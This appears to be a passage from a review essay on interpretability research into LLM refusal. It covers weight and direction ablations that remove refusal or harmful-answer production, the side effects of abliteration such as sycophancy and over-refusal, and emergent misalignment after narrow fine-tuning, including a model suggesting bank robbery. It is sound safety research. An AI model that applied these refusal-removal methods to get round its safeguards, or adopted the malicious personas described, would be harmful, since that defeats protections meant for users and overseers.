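Most of the ablations so far removed refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, instead tried to remove the ability to write a harmful answer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B.

They began with harmful answers that each model had written with refusal bypassed. For each answer they computed the loss *L*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Each weight *w* then gets an importance score:

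*I* = *w* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −*I*. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient is +0.2, the score is +0.1, so removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer more likely. The sign therefore distinguishes weights that make harmful answers more likely from weights that make them less likely, which a score based on size alone can't do.

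Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over about 400 answers and listed the weights that most strongly supported those answers. They excluded the weights that mattered most, in either direction, for answering ordinary instructions, and set those left on the list to zero. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, which is at most about 80,000 weights in the Llama model. Wei and colleagues had needed to remove 2–3% of a model's weights to end most refusals.

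They then tested the models on new harmful requests about malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violations and adult content. An automatic classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, with high scores requiring specific, relevant information as well as willingness. When refusal was bypassed by the strongest method in the main tests, the removal lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. The intact Qwen models scored 0.64 and 0.66, but on a different set of requests. When refusal was bypassed in five other ways, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. The removal greatly reduces the models' ability to produce harmful content, but Llama kept about half of that ability under the hardest test.

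Ordinary abilities declined less. In Llama and the smaller Qwen, accuracy on trivia questions fell by four points, and average accuracy on a set of language tests fell by four or five. Of these abilities, instruction following declined most. These drops are larger than the half-point changes Arditi and colleagues typically saw after removing the refusal direction.

When the altered models could not refuse, they often answered harmful requests with garbled text or one repeated character. Their answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before, so general damage to their language ability would not explain the difference.

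### Controls and spillover

The method guarantees part of this selectivity because it spares the weights that ordinary tasks need, as Wei and colleagues' method did. Orgad and colleagues ran three controls that help show how much of the selectivity this does not explain.

Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and location in the model, changed almost nothing. This rules out the number of weights removed as the explanation, but the test is weak because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter.

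They also kept the chosen weights and removed the next-ranked ones instead. Harmful production fell, but less than when the chosen weights were removed. The difference was modest in Llama and large in both Qwen models. The set therefore has no sharp boundary. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more.

The third control bears most directly on the worry about searching. Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, using trivia questions, and couldn't isolate it. As factual accuracy fell, harmful production fell roughly in proportion, so the method can't separate every pair of abilities. But factual knowledge is an awkward control, because the classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific information. A model that has lost factual knowledge should therefore score lower on harmful answers even if the two abilities use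 different weights. That would be mediated pleiotropy. A narrow skill that harmful answers don't need, such as writing sonnets, would be a fairer comparison.

The weights used to produce one type of harmful content also help produce others. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one type, such as malware, after excluding every request that also involved a second type. They then removed those weights and tested the model on the second type. For almost every pair, the model produced substantially less harmful content. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped considerably, but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia. Producing hate speech and producing malware therefore seem to depend on the same module.

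The module also affects responses on some harmless subjects. Orgad and colleagues wrote benign questions about personal finance, where models also learn to refuse some requests. After the removal, Llama's refusals of these questions rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the smaller one now began with an apology in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. Standard tests of ability had shown little sign of these changes.

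### Producing, refusing, judging and explaining

Orgad and colleagues next compared four abilities: producing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, judging whether a request is harmful, and explaining why it is. They searched for the weights behind each ability and measured how removing those weights affected the other three. The table shows the main results. The judging score is the average of the model's accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests, so guessing would score 50%.

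| Model and weights removed | Harmful production (0–1) | Harmful requests refused | Judging harm | Explaining harm (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 0.55 | 85% | 98.5% | 4.6 |
| Llama, production weights | 0.04 | 99% | 84% | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusal weights | 0.73 | 6% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, none | 0.17 | 100% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, production weights | 0.00 | 100% | 89% | 3.9 |
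| Qwen, refusal weights | 0.78 | 4% | 81.5% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, judging weights | 0.07 | 81% | 50% | 4.5 |

Removing the production weights nearly eliminated harmful answers and left refusal intact. Removing the refusal weights did the reverse. Orgad and colleagues call this a double dissociation, and it meets the usual definition.

However, a single mechanism that controls whether the model refuses or answers could produce the same double dissociation. Refusing and answering are alternatives, so anything that makes a model less inclined to answer will tend to make it refuse more. Orgad and colleagues also took the refusal weights in the table from the opposite end of the same score, selecting one set of weights for lowering the probability of harmful answers and the other for raising it.

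The results with refusal bypassed count against the single dial. If removing the production weights only turned the dial towards refusal, harmful production should return once the model can't refuse, but it stayed well below its original level. Orgad and colleagues also used a second set of refusal weights, chosen from the model's own refusals rather than its harmful answers, and it had broadly similar effects. I trust these two results more than the neat reversal in the table.

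In Llama, the two sets of refusal weights had 0.02% of their weights in common, yet removing either one ended most refusals. Evidently, two almost disjoint sets of weights can serve the same ability. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights behind the four abilities are also largely disjoint, with every pair sharing less than 3.3% of their combined weights, but this can't show that the abilities are separate.

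Recognizing harm is not cleanly separable from producing it. Removing the weights Llama uses to produce harmful content raised the share of harmless requests it called harmful from 2% to 32%. In Qwen, the removal lowered the score for its explanations by 1.1 points on a scale with a four-point range. Orgad and colleagues describe the ability to recognize harm as "largely preserved", which is fair for Llama's explanations but overstates how well its judgements held up.

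These scores also come from runs with refusal bypassed. Without the bypass, removing Qwen's production weights raised its refusal rate from 1% to 99% on requests just to explain why something was harmful. Most of that loss is mediated pleiotropy, because the removal made the model refuse, which stopped it from explaining. Bypassing refusal restored most of the explanations, as supplying heme restored drug resistance in the yeast strain without *YHR045W*. The remaining loss is the better estimate of any direct effect.

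Removing refusal damaged the recognition of harm. Without their refusal weights, Llama wrongly called 39% of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen recognized only 63% of harmful ones. With the second, much larger set of refusal weights removed, Qwen recognized 18%, and some of its explanations were absurd. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

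Removing Qwen's judging weights seems to complete another double dissociation, because the model then called every request harmless but still refused 81% of the harmful ones. But it could also still explain what was wrong with them, with a score of 4.5, so it may have lost the ability to answer "yes" rather than the ability to recognize harm. Its average on the language tests, which include yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which supports this reading. In Llama, Orgad and colleagues couldn't remove judging selectively, because trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed along with it.

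Refusal is also concentrated in fewer layers than the production of harmful content. Removing only the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers, 11–16% of each model's depth, had the same effect as removing all of them. For harmful production, no block of consecutive layers covering half the model was enough in either Qwen model. In Llama, one block of that size was enough, but no block covering a quarter of the model was.

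These results show that the production weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful output, at least in the finished model. Orgad and colleagues state explicitly that the results don't show these weights are sufficient. A model that keeps only these weights collapses, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and everything else that ordinary writing requires. Removing the weights also didn't erase what the model knows. Further training on a small number of harmful examples largely restored harmful production, though some of the recovered answers were harmful in form but had no usable content.

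### How alignment training changes separability

Alignment training teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues asked whether the weights used to produce harmful content are separable before this training. They removed increasing numbers of weights and recorded how far harmful production fell before trivia accuracy dropped by five points. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful production fell by 92% in the aligned version and 48% in the version without alignment training.

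OLMo 3 7B allows a finer comparison because its developer, Ai2, publishes copies of the model from successive stages of training. The first column of results below is for models that could still refuse, and the second is for models whose refusal weights Orgad and colleagues had also removed.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Reduction in harmful production | Reduction with refusal weights also removed |
|---|---|---|
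| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (favouring the better of two answers) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, removing the weights reduces harmful output mainly by making the model refuse, and more than half of the reduction disappears when the model can't refuse. After preference training, most of the reduction remains even without refusal. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment first adds a gate that limits harmful production, then concentrates production itself in a smaller, more separable set of weights, a change they call mechanistic compression. A result from an instruction-tuned Mistral model without explicit safety training is consistent with this: once the model could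 no longer refuse, removing weights reduced its harmful production by only 12%.

Other explanations are still possible, because each stage also adds more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of alignment. Separability had already risen sharply during training on long texts, before the alignment stages. A five-point loss is also sizeable for these models, which answer at most 45% of the trivia questions correctly to begin with.

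The Qwen models fit this pattern less well, because their production weights were highly separable even before alignment training, with reductions of about 93%. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data already contained examples of refusal, since the 32-billion-parameter version refused or gave warnings in 40% of cases. But OLMo refused or gave warnings in 45% of cases after mid-training and was far less separable. Model size may be part of the explanation. Among the aligned Qwen models, harmful production could not be separated in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, could be separated only with significant side effects in the 7-billion version, and was separated most successfully in the two largest.

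If the account is right, how closely producing harm is tied to a model's other abilities depends on its training as well as its architecture. A result from a lightly aligned 2023 model may not hold for a heavily aligned one.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Activations provide a second line of evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those slightly later in the prompt, after the fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

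Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions: harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the instruction, the model's activity for accepted harmful requests resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but at the later position it resembled its activity for other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests showed the same switch, resembling other harmless requests at first and other refused requests later. Activity at the first position thus seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and activity at the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

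Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another way to tell their effects apart. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a request about baking a cake changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

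This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction but weaker evidence about the refusal direction. "No" is the correct answer for a cake, but the refusal direction might promote that word anyway. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. More likely, the direction promotes negative words regardless of the model's assessment of harm, which could hide a change in that assessment. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as triggering tokens that signify refusal, which fits with the neurons that Liu and colleagues linked to refusal wording.

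*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar split in a multilingual model. The signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is weak even in the middle layers, where it is strongest. The change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers and nearly at right angles to the harm signal throughout, with cosines of at most 0.10. A model like this could detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse unevenly across them, much as Wang and colleagues suspected.

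The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on how researchers measure it, so a single cosine is a poor summary of how separate the two are in a model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. It also reports 0.98 for the same model when both directions come from the last token of the instruction and from overlapping sets of requests, and 0.49 within the model's written reasoning. The angle also varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the directions closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers.

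Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on what refusal depends on are more informative. The main one used OLMo 3 7B and 42 matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activity, along directions that distinguish moral from neutral text, from one request in each pair to the other and measured how far the model's tendencies to refuse and to disapprove shifted. Copying 16 of these directions produced 66% of the shift in moral judgement that copying all the activity did, and 24% of the shift in refusal. The shift in refusal stopped growing after three directions, at about the size that a single harm direction would produce. Refusal in this model apparently depends on a narrow signal of harm and does not depend on most of what the model uses for moral judgement.

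OLMo's refusal behaviour is weak, which limits the test, and the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the shifts were about equal, at 85% for refusal and 79% for judgement. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were unclear.

Ablation shows the same contrast between OLMo and Llama. Removing OLMo's refusal direction left its accuracy on moral judgements almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had no effect. Orgad and colleagues also found that judging harm was harder to isolate in Llama than in Qwen. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that refusing and judging are more entangled in Llama 3.1 8B than in some other models.

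### Coupling the two by training

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a request can activate one without the other. Chua and colleagues examined harmful requests that had bypassed refusal. Some activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, some did the opposite, and some activated neither. In most cases the harm signal appeared, or reappeared, while the model was writing its answer, too late for it to switch to refusing.

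They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the penalty during training was

penalty = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

where *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ measure how strongly the harmfulness and refusal directions are active and *m* is a target level. A similar penalty applied while the model wrote its answer. Over four kinds of attempt to bypass refusal, average harmful compliance fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. Over-refusal on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous also fell, from 11% to 3.5% and from 9% to 2.6%, and scores for general ability hardly changed.

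Ordinary training on the same examples reduced compliance by a smaller amount, and it more than doubled over-refusal. Chua and colleagues attribute their method's better results to the coupling. But their method also penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests, which ordinary training did not, and this penalty may explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

It's also unclear whether the training connects the two directions causally. Each term in the penalty can reach zero independently, so a model could learn to activate both directions on the same requests without one causing the other. Ablation could settle this. If recognizing harm now contributes more to refusal, removing the harmfulness direction should eliminate more refusals in the trained model than in the original. The method was least effective on requests that had activated neither direction, where Llama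 still complied 29% of the time, and Chua and colleagues report that a modest amount of harmful training undoes the method's effects.

### Safety as several traits

A single safety score combines refusing, recognizing harm and producing harm into one measure, although an ablation can move them in opposite directions in these models. Llama without the weights it uses to produce harm would get an excellent score because it writes almost no harmful answers, yet it refuses most ordinary questions about money and calls a third of harmless requests harmful. Qwen without the weights it uses to judge harm would have a refusal count only slightly worse than the original's.

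The chart of components and behaviours should therefore have at least four columns instead of one: refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, recognizing harm, and producing harmful content when refusal is bypassed. The evidence is strongest for separating production from refusal. Recognition is only partly separable from production and refusal, and less so in Llama than in Qwen.

Some columns may need dividing further. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) distinguishes Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful content from its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt contains. Ablating the features linked to each kind selectively reduced refusals of that kind. These selective reductions are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the angles between refusal directions.

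How a model recognizes harm may also vary with the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues say in a forum post on their work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise finds that the directions for different harms stay related during training but don't merge into one. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for producing different harms are widely shared, so a model may recognize malware and hate speech in partly different ways but use largely the same weights to write both.

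## What else changes when refusal is removed

Most of the studies so far looked for side effects closely related to refusal, such as a loss of the ability to judge harm, or used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Several recent studies look more widely, as the mouse screens do. They alter one component of a model and measure behaviour with no obvious connection to refusal.

### Side effects on nine kinds of behaviour

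Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) come closest to a mouse screen in *SteeringSafety*. They altered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods that add a direction to a model's activations or subtract one, then scored the models on 18 datasets. The datasets cover refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination (contradictory or unsupported statements), reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviour. Social behaviour includes sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and user retention (attempts to prolong a conversation unnecessarily).

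To summarize the side effects on a group of tests, they calculated

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the average change is −0.5, but the entanglement is √12.5, or about 3.5. Opposite changes therefore don't cancel out in this measure. Random errors don't either, so very small values may be mostly noise. The table shows the results of trying to suppress refusal, averaged over models and methods. The last column is based on squared changes, and the row for moral judgement leaves out political views.

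| Behaviour | Entanglement, in points | Share of the change that was for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 99% |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 92% |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

Social behaviour worsened most, with significant declines in the scores for sycophancy and user retention. Reasoning hardly changed, which may be why studies that mainly tested knowledge and reasoning found so few side effects.

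These averages probably understate how much else changes when refusal is actually removed. With three of the five methods, the models still complied with fewer than 7% of harmful requests in the validation set. If those three did not change social behaviour, the methods that did remove refusal must have shifted it by about 20 points or more. Siu and colleagues also discarded directions that noticeably changed a model's answers to harmless instructions, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

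Part of the decline in social behaviour could be mediated by the loss of refusals. A model scores well on tests of user retention and human-like claims when it declines to act as a friend or to claim human feelings. Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety-related direction from Gemma 2 9B also ended more than half of its refusals of requests that treat it as human. Losing those refusals would lower a model's scores even if it behaved the same in other conversations. Sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because the alternative to agreeing with a user's bad idea is seldom a refusal.

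The scoring may also have distorted the results. GPT-4o scored answers of at most 64 tokens, so the scores missed any criticism a model would have added later. On these tests, its agreement with human judges averages 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Siu and colleagues advise treating the results for social behaviour as trends rather than precise measurements.

The effects on bias and morality depended on the model. With refusal suppressed, Llama did much worse at rejecting toxic statements about demographic groups and at choosing the right answer to short moral dilemmas. Both effects were negligible in Qwen. This fits the results of Reblitz-Richardson and of Orgad and colleagues, which also suggested that refusing and judging are more entangled in Llama 3.1 8B than in some other models.

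In these tests, the model picks from a set of answers, so a loss of refusals is unlikely to explain the change in Llama directly. The removed direction may carry some of the information Llama uses to recognize harm, in which case removing it would impair both refusal and moral judgement. Or it may overlap with an unrelated direction that moral judgement needs, and the effect would be an artefact of that overlap. Siu and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which models pack many features into shared neurons, but only as a hypothesis.

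Unusable answers may also have lowered the morality scores. The largest fall when refusal was suppressed was 26 points, or 195 of the 750 questions in a run. Over 25 runs with different alterations, Llama gave 644 answers to the morality test that matched neither option. If many of them came from one run, they could account for much of a fall that size. About two thirds of Llama's answers on political opinions were unusable, so Siu and colleagues scored that test by comparing the probabilities of the two options, but they kept the original scoring for morality.

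### Stock forecasts with nothing to refuse

Researchers can keep lost refusals from affecting their results by choosing a task that never triggers refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models play the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a stock would rise or fall. (Abliteration is a common name for permanently removing a refusal direction from a model's weights.) Every model read the same analysts' briefs and debate about each stock. Weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between models should reflect their inclinations rather than their skill.

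Fafuła compared the original versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with altered versions that came from a single publisher. Each week for 18 weeks, each of the four models made five decisions about each of 60 Warsaw stocks, 21,600 decisions in total. The models also stated their confidence and wrote one sentence against their own decision, which Fafuła calls a confession. The table shows how the altered versions differed from the originals. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference in the share of bets on a rise are 8.5 to 16.0 percentage points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen.

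| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered and confirmed |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words of confession | −0.95 | −2.17 | Preregistered, but with a word list made afterwards |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
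| Bets with a horizon of one week | −0.24 points | −42.0 points | Exploratory |

Before collecting the data, Fafuła preregistered three predictions: that the altered models would bet on rises more often, report low confidence less often and use fewer words of doubt. Only the first was cleanly confirmed. The second failed because almost no decision by any model fell below the planned low-confidence threshold of 0.45. With a looser threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, the share of Gemma's decisions made with low confidence rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of what was predicted. Fafuła reports the result on doubt as exploratory because the word list was not ready in time.

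The original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without a refusal, so lost refusals can't explain the extra optimism. Fafuła acknowledges that the alteration may have made the models more positive or agreeable in general. A more positive model would probably bet on rises more often, so the optimism could still be an indirect effect. Testing this would require tasks outside finance.

The simulated returns are a clear example of mediated pleiotropy. On the 20 largest companies, the altered Gemma made an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell. The original stayed within 0.05% of zero in both. None of the four models showed any skill at choosing stocks, but a model that bets on rises more often will still gain more in a rising market and lose more in a falling one.

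A rising market doesn't explain the difference in optimism, because both versions of each model read the same material. The altered versions also bet on rises more often than the unaltered ones in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

The main limitation is the small number of models. The confidence intervals account for differences between weeks, but the evidence for any general claim about removing refusal comes from two pairs of models doing one task in one language, Polish. If removing refusal raised or lowered each model's bets at random, both models' bets would rise a quarter of the time. Their confidence shifted in opposite directions, which would happen by chance half the time. These opposite shifts are also weak evidence against the idea that altered models simply speak more freely, which should raise confidence everywhere. Fafuła argues that they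 count against it, but Gemma's average confidence fell by less than a hundredth of the scale.

The study also didn't test an unrelated edit of similar size. If any such edit would have changed the bets, the effect couldn't be attributed to removing refusal. Fafuła replies that damage should produce erratic answers and failures to follow instructions, whereas the altered models almost always followed the required format and shifted consistently. This is only partly convincing, because a random edit applies to every decision a model makes and could easily push them all the same way. The publisher's exact procedure also isn't fully public, so the edit may have changed more than the refusal direction.

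### A faulty template that looked like a side effect

Fafuła did catch two spurious effects. Software arranges a conversation's messages for a model using a chat template supplied with the model's files. The altered Gemma came with an older template that garbled the instructions by wrapping them in programming symbols and replacing line breaks with codes. Fafuła found this by comparing the exact tokens each version received, then discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original template.

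The other problem was in an earlier pilot, which used copies of the original and altered models that had been compressed with different programs. The altered copy seemed to have lost its low-confidence answers, which looked like an "excision of doubt". With uncompressed copies, Gemma reported low confidence more often after the alteration, although it still used words of doubt less often. The pilot's decisions also varied across five repeats in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the final study.

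A mutant mouse and a normal mouse from a different breeding line differ in many genes besides the mutated one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the mutation's effect. Similarly, an altered model that someone else has published can differ from the original in its template or compression as well as its refusal direction. Researchers mostly avoid this problem if they ablate the refusal direction themselves while the model runs.

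### Truthfulness and multiple-choice tests

The most repeatable side effect is a drop on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues both observed it. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a larger drop in Llama 3.3 70B in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*.

Wuhrmann and colleagues wanted a model that could translate and summarize rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, many of which describe sexual or violent crimes. Removing refusal directions reduced refusals of this work from 6.8% to zero and content warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%. On a separate test, compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. Scores for exam questions, everyday reasoning and following instructions changed by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.5 points, while the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, from 71.5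 to 64.4. The researchers tested one model and give no margins of error for these scores. But TruthfulQA has about 800 questions, so the standard error of each score should be about 1.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

The alteration may also have made some summaries more faithful. One automatic judge flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for leaving out or softening explicit details, compared with 3.7% after the alteration. This softening could be a milder form of the same trait as refusal, since omitting the worst part of a ruling is a partial refusal to summarize it. The evidence is weak, because automatic judges agreed poorly about which summaries were softened, and the two models' summaries differed in length.

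It isn't clear why truthfulness falls. Some of the drop comes from the choice of direction, because Wollschläger and colleagues made the drop smaller by optimizing the direction. The rest could come from losing a single function that refusal and truthfulness both depend on. Correcting a misconception and declining a request both involve going against what the user seems to want, and a model that had lost some of its tendency to do this would refuse less, agree more and accept more false premises. But the honesty scores in *SteeringSafety*, which combine TruthfulQA with a test of whether a model subtly alters an opinion it rephrases, mostly improved. None of these studies tests the explanation by restoring one behaviour and checking whether the others recover.

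The flat scores on other tests may be less reassuring than they look. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. On its own, this suggests that the direction is unrelated to the model's knowledge.

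However, multiple-choice questions barely activate the refusal direction. When Epifantsev and colleagues asked questions that Llama usually refused, the model's activations had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction. When they added answer options and an instruction to reply with one letter, the cosine fell to less than 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The direction then accounts for less than 0.16% (0.04²) of an activation's squared length, so subtracting it changes very little. The result is therefore weak evidence that refusal and knowledge are separate.

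The instruction to answer with a letter seems to matter most. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding it reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05. Many of the tests that show little change after ablation, including MMLU, also use multiple-choice questions, so they may miss side effects that would appear in ordinary conversation. Multiple-choice tests can detect some side effects, since one showed a change in Llama's moral judgement, but open-ended answers are more likely to reveal them.

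### Reducing sycophancy and measuring refusal

If suppressing refusal makes a model more sycophantic, making it less sycophantic might strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They compared sycophantic and independent answers to the same requests and picked the sparse-autoencoder feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer.

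They then trained each model on a mixture of sycophantic answers and ordinary instructions. In some runs they added the sycophancy feature to the model's activations during training. The added feature already pushed the model towards the sycophantic answers, so training needed to change the weights less. Once the researchers stopped adding the feature, these models were less sycophantic than models trained on the same answers without it, though not necessarily less sycophantic than the base models they started from.

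In the largest model, this method reduced sycophancy by 53.5 points, but refusal of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic and hardly changed refusal. Random features sometimes improved refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so the small gain in the largest model may be unrelated to sycophancy.

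This counts against the idea that sycophancy is the main reason models comply with harmful requests. The result is more striking because the experiment was slightly biased towards finding a link. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of request that Wang and colleagues used to find the sycophancy feature, and they counted compliance as the sycophantic answer.

Sycophancy and refusal did appear linked when users applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a short appeal to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to each harmful request. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers reduced refusal of these requests by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Selected models trained with the added feature refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than those with ordinary training. The researchers describe some of these training runs as exploratory,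 so the size of the recovery is less certain than the finding that refusal did not improve without pressure.

The two experiments are compatible, because suppressing refusal could increase sycophancy even if changing sycophancy has little effect on refusal. In the same way, raising LDL cholesterol increases the risk of heart disease, but treating a damaged heart does not lower LDL. The same pattern could also arise if the refusal direction affected the two behaviours separately, so these results don't distinguish mediated from direct pleiotropy. The experiments also used different models, and one changed activations while the other changed training. A closer comparison would suppress refusal and reduce sycophancy in the same model.

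### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also teach a model one new behaviour, rather than remove a component as in ablation, and see what else changes. They do this through narrow fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on one specific task. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and described again in *Nature* in 2026. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

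*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

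Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to be a by-product of losing refusal. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they trained reasoning models by rewarding bad answers, the versions without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, so safety training may offer some protection in that setting.

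To find a mechanism, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after training. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, while subtracting it from the misaligned models improved their behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar control in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding single features to these models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

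Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens that character and makes its other behaviour more likely too. If they are right, the bad car advice and the suggestion to rob a bank both come from the same character, rather than one causing the other. This would be direct pleiotropy with a single underlying function.

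However, different features of the persona affect different behaviours. The toxic feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Different kinds of bad advice also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. "Misalignment", like safety, probably needs several columns in the chart of components and behaviours.

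Broad misalignment is easier to reverse than the narrow habit of writing insecure code. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it briefly on correct examples. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the two effects are at least partly separable.

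Orgad and colleagues took answers from models that had already learned one kind of bad advice and found a sparse set of weights that supported those answers but mattered less for ordinary tasks. They removed these weights from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models before any narrow training, then trained the models on bad medical advice, extreme sports advice or risky financial advice. In every case, the altered models gave fewer misaligned answers outside the subject of their training than unaltered models.

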